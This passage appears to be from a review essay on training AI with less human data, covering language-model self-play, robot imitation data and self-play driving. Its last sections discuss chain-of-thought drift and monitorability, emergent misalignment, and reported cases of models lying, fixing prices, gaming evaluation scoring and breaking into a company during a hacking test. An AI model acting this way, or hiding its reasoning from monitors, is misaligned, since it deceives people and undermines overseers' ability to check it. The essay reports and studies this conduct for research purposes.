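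The fixed judge alone accounts for about 80 per cent of the gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones. That judge was an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on preferences that people and AI systems had selected together. So the method needed no new human preferences, but much of its improvement came from a model already trained on some.

Tasks from people may also be better for conversation. J-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.2 to 28.6 per cent. Yin and colleagues trained the same base model on 5,000 chat requests with a fixed reward model, and it scored 61.2 per cent. The two projects used different reward models and amounts of training, so the requests may explain only part of the gap.

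### Why self-play stalls

Self-play often stops helping after a few rounds. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a proposer can make its questions longer without making them more useful. It might add a story about a farmer to an algebra problem, even though the solver's actual weakness is failing to check when two quantities can be equal. Different questions can also expose the same weakness, so a reward based only on difficulty doesn't identify what the solver should practise next. When the answers come from majority votes, mistakes can build up from round to round.

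Several teams have responded by reintroducing human material, much as SPADE used documents to keep its games varied. SPICE bases its questions on a collection of documents. R-Few shows the proposer human-labelled examples. DARC uses documents and explicit difficulty targets, and gives the model that supplies the answers access to the documents.

Wei and colleagues tried another solution, DiagEvo. A separate language model compares the solver's failed attempts with attempts that gave the majority answer, and describes where the reasoning went wrong. The method stores these descriptions and counts how often each mistake recurs. The proposer then writes questions aimed at the most frequent mistakes, plus some with no set target. The method also discards a question if the two most common answers get similar numbers of votes.

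Wei and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, taking some rivals' scores from the DARC paper:

| Method | What it adds | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Absolute Zero | Software that runs code | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | Majority votes | 47.9% | 53.8% |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.2% | 53.9% |
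| R-Few | Human-labelled examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| DARC | Documents and difficulty targets | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| DiagEvo | A model that diagnoses mistakes | 53.5% | 57.4% |

All three methods with human material did better than the two without it, though SPICE's lead over R-Zero on the larger model was tiny. DiagEvo used no documents or human examples and did even better, which suggests that the others lacked direction more than they lacked human text. But its diagnostician was a finished assistant model that had learned largely from people. Even the best method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only about 7 points, while pretraining had taken it from nothing to 50.

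### Pretraining on the output of programs

Cowsik and colleagues went further in September 2026 and used no human text. They wanted to know whether a model that had never seen natural data could learn patterns that help it predict text, pictures or music.

The method starts with two small models with random settings. One, the generator, writes short programs for a universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any calculation. The machine's language has eight basic instructions, such as moving to the next memory cell, adding one, repeating a section and printing a number. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. Each program prints a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the other model, the learner, trains to predict the next byte.

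One program the generator found prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. To predict 11, the learner has to detect that the numbers rise by two. Another program prints a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Programs can also read random numbers, so the same program may print something different each time it runs.

The generator needs a reward for programs that teach the learner something. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because the hardest sequence to predict is pure noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead use

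r = |⟨g, P(θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here g is the direction in which the program's output would change the learner's loss. θ_now is the learner's current settings, θ_past is its settings at the halfway point of its training so far, and P adjusts for the size of the learner's steps. The angle brackets denote a measure of how well the two directions line up. If the learner has already mastered a sequence, g is close to zero. Noise pushes the settings in directions unrelated to earlier progress. A sequence scores highest when the learner can still learn from it and it builds on what the learner has been learning. The researchers chose this formula after trying several others on small models.

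Self-play found structured programs much faster than random sampling did. The generator was producing Fibonacci sequences by round 512 at the latest, while none of 164 million randomly drawn programs, about 160,000 rounds' worth, produced one.

### How well it transfers to human data

The researchers then tested the learner on data it had never trained on, converted to bytes. The table shows how many bits it needed per byte. Lower is better, and a model that guesses blindly needs 8. These results are for combinations of four models with 1 million parameters each:

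| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The random bytes are a useful check, since no model can predict them. The DNA file uses only eight symbols, the four DNA letters in upper and lower case, and a model can reach 3 bits by limiting its predictions to those symbols. If it also learns that long stretches stay in the same case, it has four letters left to choose from, which takes about 2 bits. A learner that reaches 2.29 bits may therefore have learned to use such regularities without learning anything specific to DNA.

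The learner still predicts text far worse than an ordinary language model. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 2.84 bits per token, or about 0.7 bits per byte at four bytes per token. It therefore gives the correct next byte a typical probability of 61 per cent, compared with about 2.5 per cent for the learner at 5.34 bits. Using only the frequency of each character in English would reduce the learner's figure to roughly 4.5 bits. The ordinary model is 7,000 times larger, and larger self-play models did better than small ones, but a model can't learn English words it has never seen just by being larger.

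The more interesting result is how the loss falls with more computing. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is the computing used. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times more computing removed about 25 per cent of the loss above the floor E. Published values for models trained on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to 10 to 20 per cent. On C code and formal mathematics, self-play improved more slowly than training on the real thing.

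A similar α doesn't mean that self-play will catch up, because E is different. A model trained on programs approaches a much higher floor. The researchers explain this by dividing what a model learns into two parts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, and C is now a constant. D_c stands for contingent information, such as how to spell "Wednesday" or who won an election. D_u stands for universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and counting. Human text supplies both, but programs can supply only universal structure. Self-play can therefore shrink the D_u term, but the D_c term doesn't change however long training continues. For this reason, Cowsik and colleagues don't see their method as a replacement for natural data.

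The learner did acquire some general skills. After seeing some examples, and without further training, it could reverse a string or look up an entry in a list almost perfectly. It also learned to add two numbers from about eight examples, first getting the lower half of the binary digits right and then the upper half.

Other groups have used simpler artificial data, including formal languages (sets of strings that follow fixed grammatical rules) and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). Cowsik and colleagues cite both as evidence that a model can learn useful patterns from data that isn't human language. In their comparison, training on randomly generated grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for pictures, music and speech. A person had chosen the grammars because language has a similar nested structure, so part of the grammars'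 advantage came from human knowledge of text.

The method might also give ordinary training a head start. A model of 24.4 million parameters that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish learning, while one that began with random settings needed 496 million. For pictures, the numbers were 421 and 588 million. Both models went through the same recordings and pictures several times, so self-play mostly reduced repetition rather than the amount of distinct human data needed. The comparison also leaves out the computing used for self-play. By the end of training, the two models' losses were much closer together.

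All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and their developers used real text and DNA to choose some training settings, but not to train the models. The experiment shows that models can learn some of what they normally learn from people from the output of programs instead, because it contains the same patterns. It doesn't show how much of what an essay-writing model learns from people could be replaced this way.

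### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and he and Sutton later argued that AI should learn mostly from experience. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which has $1.1 billion in funding and aims to build systems that learn by reinforcement instead of from human data. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works beyond games.

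To go beyond them, the company will need environments that are much richer than a Go board but still give clear results quickly. Explorer-Zero's simulated apps are a small step in that direction, and people took months to make them. If such environments have to imitate offices, laboratories and markets in detail, a system that learns without human examples could still depend on people to build them.

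## Robots and vehicles that learn from human movement

A robot can practise in the real world, so nobody has to build an environment for it. But real practice is slow, and a robot that starts with random movements could practise for years without folding a towel. Most developers therefore have robots imitate people first, which requires recordings of how people move.

### Why there is so little to imitate

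A language model can train directly on forum posts, but people who fold towels usually leave no record of how they did it. Although online videos show people handling objects, they don't contain the commands that would make a robot's joints do the same.

Developers therefore have to make most of this data themselves. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they call the largest open set of demonstrations by remotely operated robots. Its 134,806 recordings cover 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. They total 3,553 hours, about as long as a person is awake in seven months.

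A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Reading them at that speed would take 15 million hours, and recent models train on about a hundred times as much text. Comparing hours of reading with hours of robot data is rough, because an hour of robot data also contains video and thousands of joint readings, but the gap between the two is very large.

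Pooling existing robot datasets helps only a little. *MM-ABC* (2026) combined 12 of them and had 5,166 hours left after cleaning, across 17 types of robot. Video filmed from a person's own viewpoint is easier to collect. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) used up to 50,000 hours of it, and Jacobs reports in *AI has read everything on the internet* that Scale AI has gathered more than 100,000 hours.

### Operating robots remotely

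In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while it does the task. To record the 1,718-hour dataset *FineART* (2026), operators moved one pair of mechanical arms by hand while a second pair copied the movements. The system logged the second pair's joints 300 times a second and filmed the scene with four cameras, two of them on the robot's wrists.

Training on these recordings is imitation learning in which the model predicts movements instead of tokens. At each moment, the models of Allshire and colleagues take in three camera images and 14 numbers describing the robot's joints, and output the next 30 target positions for those joints, which cover one second of movement. Training brings these targets closer to the recorded ones.

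When operators record movements by controlling a robot, the recordings already fit the robot's body and don't have to be converted. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Construction Physics suggests that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Each operator also needs a robot. AgiBot-World, an earlier dataset of 3,000 hours, used one that costs $30,000.

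Thousands of hours of training data don't guarantee a reliable robot. Allshire and colleagues compared several designs after training them on 7,000 hours of their own data. The best design overall had a strict success rate of 73.5 per cent at throwing plastic bottles into a bin, 23.2 per cent at loading plates into a rack and 2.0 per cent at turning mugs the right way up.

### Gloves and exoskeletons

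A person can also wear the sensors. *BiDex-100* (2026) uses an exoskeleton glove that measures finger-joint angles and a headset that tracks the wrists and points on the hands. Operators used these devices to control simulated robots. Some companies have people do ordinary chores in gloves or exoskeletons that force them to move somewhat like a robot, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

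Software then converts the wearer's joint angles into angles for the robot's joints. This works best when the two hands are alike. If the robot has three fingers, the software needs a rule for handling the movements of the wearer's other two. Equipment that restricts the wearer avoids some of these problems, but it prevents the person from using their full dexterity. A glove that measures only joint angles doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

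### Video from the wearer's viewpoint

In Karur, a textile city in India, Naveen Kumar folds towels with a camera on his forehead for the data company Objectways. Jacobs reports that Kumar and his colleagues often discard hundreds of recordings because of a missed step or a misplaced item. In May, the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film the cleaners and sell the recordings.

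The camera records no joint angles, so software has to estimate the movement from the images. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Nvidia did this with 20,854 hours of video. The software first works out how the camera moved, to separate hand movement from head movement. It then locates 21 points on each hand and describes the wrist's path relative to its starting position. Finally, it searches for angles of the robot hand's 22 joints that match the human fingers as closely as the robot's limits allow.

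With a model trained only on wrist movements and no finger data, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. Recording only the wrist and fingertips worked better, but small errors in a fingertip's position could produce joint angles that made no sense.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how much the amount of video matters. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and fine-tuned each one on robot demonstrations of five tasks, which included sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. With partial credit for unfinished attempts, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting human movements, which tracked the robot's performance closely, followed the formula

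L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. D is probably in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

The researchers see no diminishing returns in this range. But under the formula, each doubling of the amount of video brings the same improvement, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. The error would also reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

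*Open-HumanWAM* found a smaller benefit on a simulated benchmark. The success rate was 69.5 per cent without human video, 71.2 per cent with 100 hours and 80.0 per cent with 10,000 hours. That is a gain of about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in video beyond 100 hours.

For the same collection time, human video can train a robot better than robot data can. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot that learned to serve bread from 30 minutes of human video succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when the same model was trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. People moved more smoothly, paused less and varied their movements more than the teleoperated robot did. This comparison covers only one task.

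Robots trained on human video still need robot demonstrations. The *EgoScale* scaling experiment used 100 for each of four tasks and 20 for a fifth, shirt rolling. Zheng and colleagues reduced this need by adding a training stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras and tasks. The robot then scored 0.88 at folding a shirt with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models that skipped either the large video collection or the added stage failed at this.

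### Walking and hammering in simulation

Robots mostly learn to walk without human demonstrations. The company Figure put a digital copy of its humanoid robot in a physics simulator and rewarded it over millions of attempts until it could walk. The trained model then worked on the physical robot. According to Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoids now teaches them to walk this way.

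Simulators never match real friction, weight or motor strength exactly. Developers therefore use domain randomisation, which varies these values between attempts. A robot that can walk in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds has a better chance of walking in the real one. OpenAI used the same method, with the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, to train a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, so simulation can also work for some handling tasks.

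Handling objects is generally harder to simulate than walking. A walking robot mostly pushes against firm ground, and engineers can describe those forces fairly well. A towel bends differently every time someone picks it up, and a small error in friction can change whether it slips in the simulation. Rewards are also easier to design for walking, because a robot that falls after three steps has done better than one that falls after two. A robot that waves a hammer at random may never hit the nail, so a reward for hitting it may give the robot nothing to learn from.

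Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned nothing useful when it was rewarded only for driving in a nail. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the hammer, it learned the task in about 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

More varied simulations may narrow the gap. The Allen Institute for AI used a program to generate 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated environments. A model trained on these movements could put an apple on a plate with a real robot. Its developers didn't try tasks that involve cloth, rope, food or fitting one part into another, because they consider current simulators too inaccurate for these.

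### Driving without human drivers

The strongest case against relying on human movement comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no recordings of human drivers to train their driving policy, the program that decides how a vehicle steers and accelerates. Their simulator at Apple, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one neural network.

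Each vehicle earned a reward for reaching its destination and lost some for crashing, leaving the road, running red lights or braking too hard. The simulator varied the weight of these rewards between vehicles, so some drove cautiously and a few drove against the traffic. A vehicle couldn't see the others' destinations or weights and had to learn to cope with every kind of driver. The vehicles soon had little left to learn from ordinary driving in a straight line, so training discarded up to 80 per cent of the data and kept the moments that went better or worse than expected.

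The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. At less than $5 per million kilometres, that cost under $8,000. The researchers then tested it on three benchmarks, including three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, standard routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
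| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The results on nuPlan and Waymax are the most convincing because their scenes come from recordings of real streets. GIGAFLOW had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which probably helped it on CARLA. The researchers devised the combined Waymax score themselves.

The policy drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents in cautious traffic made up of its own copies. That is little evidence of how safely it would drive among people. It has also never controlled a real car, and the simulator gave it the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

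*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving model that never imitated a human driver. This student model receives only simulated camera images, and it learned from a teacher model that was trained by self-play and has exact positions. The student had the best average scores of the methods compared, although the simulated pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings of real ones.

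Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, had much less success with a similar approach. They trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use a real car. Their best models scored 30, 27 and 23 on the three sets of CARLA routes. These scores don't refute the earlier result, because they used far less simulated experience than GIGAFLOW and models about a tenth the size, and didn't train on CARLA's maps. But the failures show how much people contribute by choosing what to reward. The cars rarely stopped at stop signs unless another vehicle was coming, because nothing rewarded them for it. Some avoided the penalty for crossing a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

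Driving suits simulation because a simulator can treat cars as rectangles on a map and end the attempt when two of them collide. It doesn't have to model the physics of the collision, whereas a simulator for a robot hand has to model contact because the hand works by touching things. Driving also comes close to meeting the conditions for self-play, except that the simulated drivers have to follow the same conventions as people.

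Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data it takes to learn those conventions. They first trained a small model to predict what human drivers do. They then trained a new policy by self-play to lower

L = L_self-play + λ × D(human model, policy)

where D measures how far the policy's choices differ from those of the human model, and λ sets how much that matters. The reward itself covered only reaching the destination, crashing and leaving the road.

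A driving model trained only by self-play caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of tests that replayed recorded human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training reduced this to 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a model that learned by imitation from 52 days of driving. However, the share of tests in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The training also used human data beyond the 30 minutes, because the simulator's maps, starting positions and destinations came from recordings of real traffic.

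### Whether robots will gather their own data

Many companies hope to need human recordings only to get robots started. Once robots can do useful work, they will record their own attempts, and developers can use those recordings to train better robots. A fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would produce 100,000 hours of data daily, about as much as Scale AI's whole collection of human footage.

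Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots need a lot of data before anyone will put them to work. The company Physical Intelligence is trying to solve it by using robots in a chocolate factory. But few robots do such work so far, and Construction Physics points out that their data is repetitive. A thousand hours of packing the same chocolates would teach a robot little about folding towels.

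Developers will therefore probably need large collections of human movement only temporarily for common tasks, though they have good reason to keep expanding them for now. The *EgoScale* robots were still improving at 20,000 hours of human data, and no fleet of working robots yet supplies data as varied. Once such fleets exist, it will make little sense to pay people to record more examples of common tasks such as folding towels.

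Smaller amounts of human data will probably remain useful for much longer. In the hammering, shirt-folding and driving experiments, a little human data could make a large difference, and new tasks will keep appearing. People's work may also shift from demonstrating whole tasks to correcting robots. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes this change for household robots. A correction shows a robot how to recover from its own mistake, which a perfect demonstration can't do.

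A fleet will also record badly folded towels, and somebody has to decide which ones count as bad. If the robots first learned to fold from people like Kumar, much of what they record will still be his technique after he stops wearing the camera.

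## Whether models trained by reward stay human-like

A robot that learned from Kumar's recordings will fold towels roughly as he does, at least at first. Language models also start out human-like, because they begin by imitating human text, but training by reward could then make them less so. A model can get nearly all its knowledge from people and still come to reason or behave in ways no person would.

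### Why the reasoning text can drift

A model trained to reason writes a chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. When it imitates worked solutions, training corrects every token of that text. If x is the problem, z the reasoning and y the answer, imitation raises

log P(z | x) + log P(y | x, z)

If the reward depends only on the final answer, training raises the chance of the right answer, however the model reaches it:

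P(y | x) = sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three $4 notebooks and two $2 pens. The model could write "The notebooks cost $12 and the pens cost $4, so the total is $16", or it could write "nb12 pn4 sum16". If both styles lead to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, they earn the same average reward, so the reward doesn't favour English. Training on that reward also makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including an odd phrase that had nothing to do with the success.

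Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reward allows unlimited drift, whereas imitating a fixed set of examples limits it. They define drift as the average over problems of

sum over all z and y of H(z, y | x) × log [H(z, y | x) / P(z, y | x)]

where H is the probability that people would write that reasoning and answer. Suppose people would choose the English version 99 per cent of the time and the shorthand 1 per cent. Counting only the reasoning, a model with the opposite habits has a drift of 4.5. A model that writes English once in a million attempts has a drift of 13.6, yet both earn the same reward.

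Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to choose between performance and readable reasoning. But their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift, even if it explains every step in perfect English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to write strangely to do well. They acknowledge that it doesn't establish how much drift ordinary training causes.

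### How much drift researchers have found

To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, either by reward or by imitating worked solutions. They cut each model's reasoning short at ten points and had three other models guess its final answer from the part that remained, without seeing the problem. A negative readability gap in the table means the guessers did worse on the reward-trained model's reasoning.

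| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward | After imitation | Readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. For example, one reward-trained model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so weaker mathematical ability doesn't explain them.

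Llama and Gemma models trained by reward from different random starting points were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained by imitation. Each reward-trained model seems to have drifted in its own direction. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reward causes drift when a task is new to the model, but they tested only three small models on one set of problems, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

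Larger models can drift much further. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) evaluated 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Reasoning generally became less readable on harder questions.

It is unclear whether the strange text helps. Accuracy fell sharply when Jose gave models only the readable parts of their reasoning, but removing parts of a calculation could do harm even if they looked like nonsense. Across many attempts at the same question, he found no real correlation between unreadable reasoning and performance. According to Sullivan and Koller, DeepSeek made R1-Zero's reasoning more readable by penalising mixed languages, which somewhat reduced its performance. But mixing languages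 isn't clearly inhuman, since bilingual people do it too.

### Whether the odd text is shorthand

Some researchers think models write strangely because they are compressing their reasoning. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers often subtract a penalty for length from the reward, and dropping filler words then raises the reward.

A length penalty changes what a model writes. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, its average response had fallen from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. By this formula, its average reward rose from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.147), even though it was wrong more often. The model had shortened its reasoning without finding a shorthand that worked as well.

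Compressed text should also be less predictable, because each token has to carry more information. In an informal comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B, however, the reward-trained version's reasoning carried about 0.7 bits less per token than that of the version tuned to follow instructions, judging by how often each token appeared. But the reward-trained model could have dropped varied, decorative wording first and begun to compress its reasoning only later. Comparing versions saved during one training run would show whether that happens.

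Some of the odd text that models write is clearly inefficient. The discussion *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter there argues that repeating a word saves nothing, and that o3's writing probably drifted because nothing kept it stable. A researcher who has studied o3's reasoning suspects that later safety training caused much of the repetition. He still expects reward to change what words mean and length penalties to compress the text, so drift and shorthand could both contribute.

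### What readable reasoning shows

Steven Byrnes argued that language models get most of their abilities from imitation. As evidence, he points out that their reasoning is still readable. If reward had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to look like random tokens from a dozen languages.

Much of the evidence from frontier models agrees with his description. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The reasoning of several frontier models on difficult benchmarks scored high. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length.

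Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argues in the opposite direction. He starts from the premise that abilities come mostly from imitation, and so expects reasoning to stay readable for some time. The two arguments are compatible, but they can't both count as evidence, because the premise of each is the conclusion of the other.

Byrnes's inference also assumes that developers don't reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. When the reward can depend on the reasoning, training may favour text that looks sensible to the grader, so the readable English could be partly a product of reward.

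A model's reasoning can also stay readable during training but come to have little effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its reasoning short at each token and measured how the probability of its final answer changed. If that probability is already high before the reasoning starts, the reasoning contributes little. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks and ended close to zero in 18. On some of these tasks, training the model to answer immediately worked just as well.

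But developers can correct this. Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and that another model could follow. The puzzle model was still as accurate as it was with ordinary reward. This suggests that making reasoning readable doesn't have to reduce performance, at least in small models on fairly simple tasks.

Models still seem to need written reasoning for long problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 can correctly answer about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. The question length that models can handle this way has doubled about every year since 2019. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says the tests covered 14 models and 43 benchmarks, and stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. A model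 that can do a few minutes of human work this way could still do a good deal of hidden calculation at each step of a longer problem.

Critics of Byrnes compare models to mathematicians, who often reach an insight through impressions they can't put into words and then write it up in familiar terms. Byrnes accepts that a model could acquire some new ways of thinking while its reasoning stays readable, but he doubts that a complete transformation could stay hidden. If a teenager spends years learning advanced mathematics, her later notes will baffle her younger self, even those in ordinary words. He thinks reward has so far changed models much less than that.

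OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because Astra controlled its chain of thought better and included less information that could incriminate it. A model's design could also make its reasoning harder to read. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) quotes safety experts who fear that other companies will extend the technique until models do all their reasoning internally, where people can't read it. People could then lose the ability to read a model's reasoning even if it stayed as human-like as before.

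### Characters learned from human text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a model behaves like a person because it is playing a human-like character. To predict the text of novels and forum arguments, it has to learn how different kinds of people talk and act. Later training then selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The idea is older, but they bring together much of the evidence for it.

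Researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to express a wish to harm people. One explanation is that training on an example makes the model more like the sort of character who would have written it. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious and a 99 per cent probability that it is conscientious. If malicious programmers add a security flaw half the time and conscientious ones 1 per cent of the time, one flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would write it, so the flawed program doesn't change the probability. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts did prevent the change in the model's wider behaviour.

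Measurements inside GPT-4o support this account. Researchers found a pattern of activity that strengthened when the model became malicious in this way, and the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Models also show human habits that no developer would have rewarded. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

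Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that 3 + 5 is 8, told the user that this was wrong, then apologised and said it was right. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a bad performance, with the model trying and failing to portray a sensible assistant. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be explained as bad acting.

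A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to set a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads, and to ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model, which had no training as an assistant, usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The assistant's preferences had spread beyond its own role and affected what the model wrote as the user.

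Marks and colleagues expect that much more training by reward could give models goals that don't belong to any human-like character, particularly in settings far from human text, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. But they didn't notice their theory becoming less useful in 2025, even though companies greatly expanded the later stages of training that year.

### Whether more reward makes models ruthless

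Byrnes expects models to become less human-like, because he thinks each increase in reinforcement learning weakens the decency they absorbed from human text. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and lying or cheating will often earn one unless the scoring detects it. Imitation keeps a model closer to how people behave, which is sometimes bad but rarely ruthless all the time. He compares current models with Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which he believes had no reinforcement learning. That chatbot misbehaved badly, but in a recognisably human way.

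Some behaviour in 2026 looks like what he describes. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI systems, found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI researchers have also seen that, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model reasoned elaborately about which behaviour an evaluation would reward.

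The evidence doesn't show whether these behaviours came from reward or from imitating people, because people also fix prices, lie in negotiations and try to find out how an examiner will mark them. A model could have learned to act like an unscrupulous trader from novels and news reports, and the instruction to maximise profits would suit that character. Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect of more reward either. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, but OpenAI had changed both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. A fair test would be to train copies of one base model with different amounts of reward, keeping everything else the same, and compare their behaviour.

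One critic thinks developers can keep a model decent by repeating the training that gave it a good character. Byrnes doubts this would work indefinitely, because such training relies on connections learned from human text, for instance that people who promise to be honest usually are. He expects those connections to fade as the model moves further from that text. Another critic proposes that equally capable AI systems judge a model's conduct and penalise deception, much as people who seemed untrustworthy lost allies during human evolution. Byrnes replies that a model trained this way may just learn not to get caught.

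Humans are the most obvious counterexample, since they pursue long-term goals and most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which he thinks work like an unusual reward function that nobody yet knows how to build. His strongest warnings are about future systems that could invent whole new fields without human help, which he believes language models will never do. Current models can therefore give only limited evidence about his main prediction.

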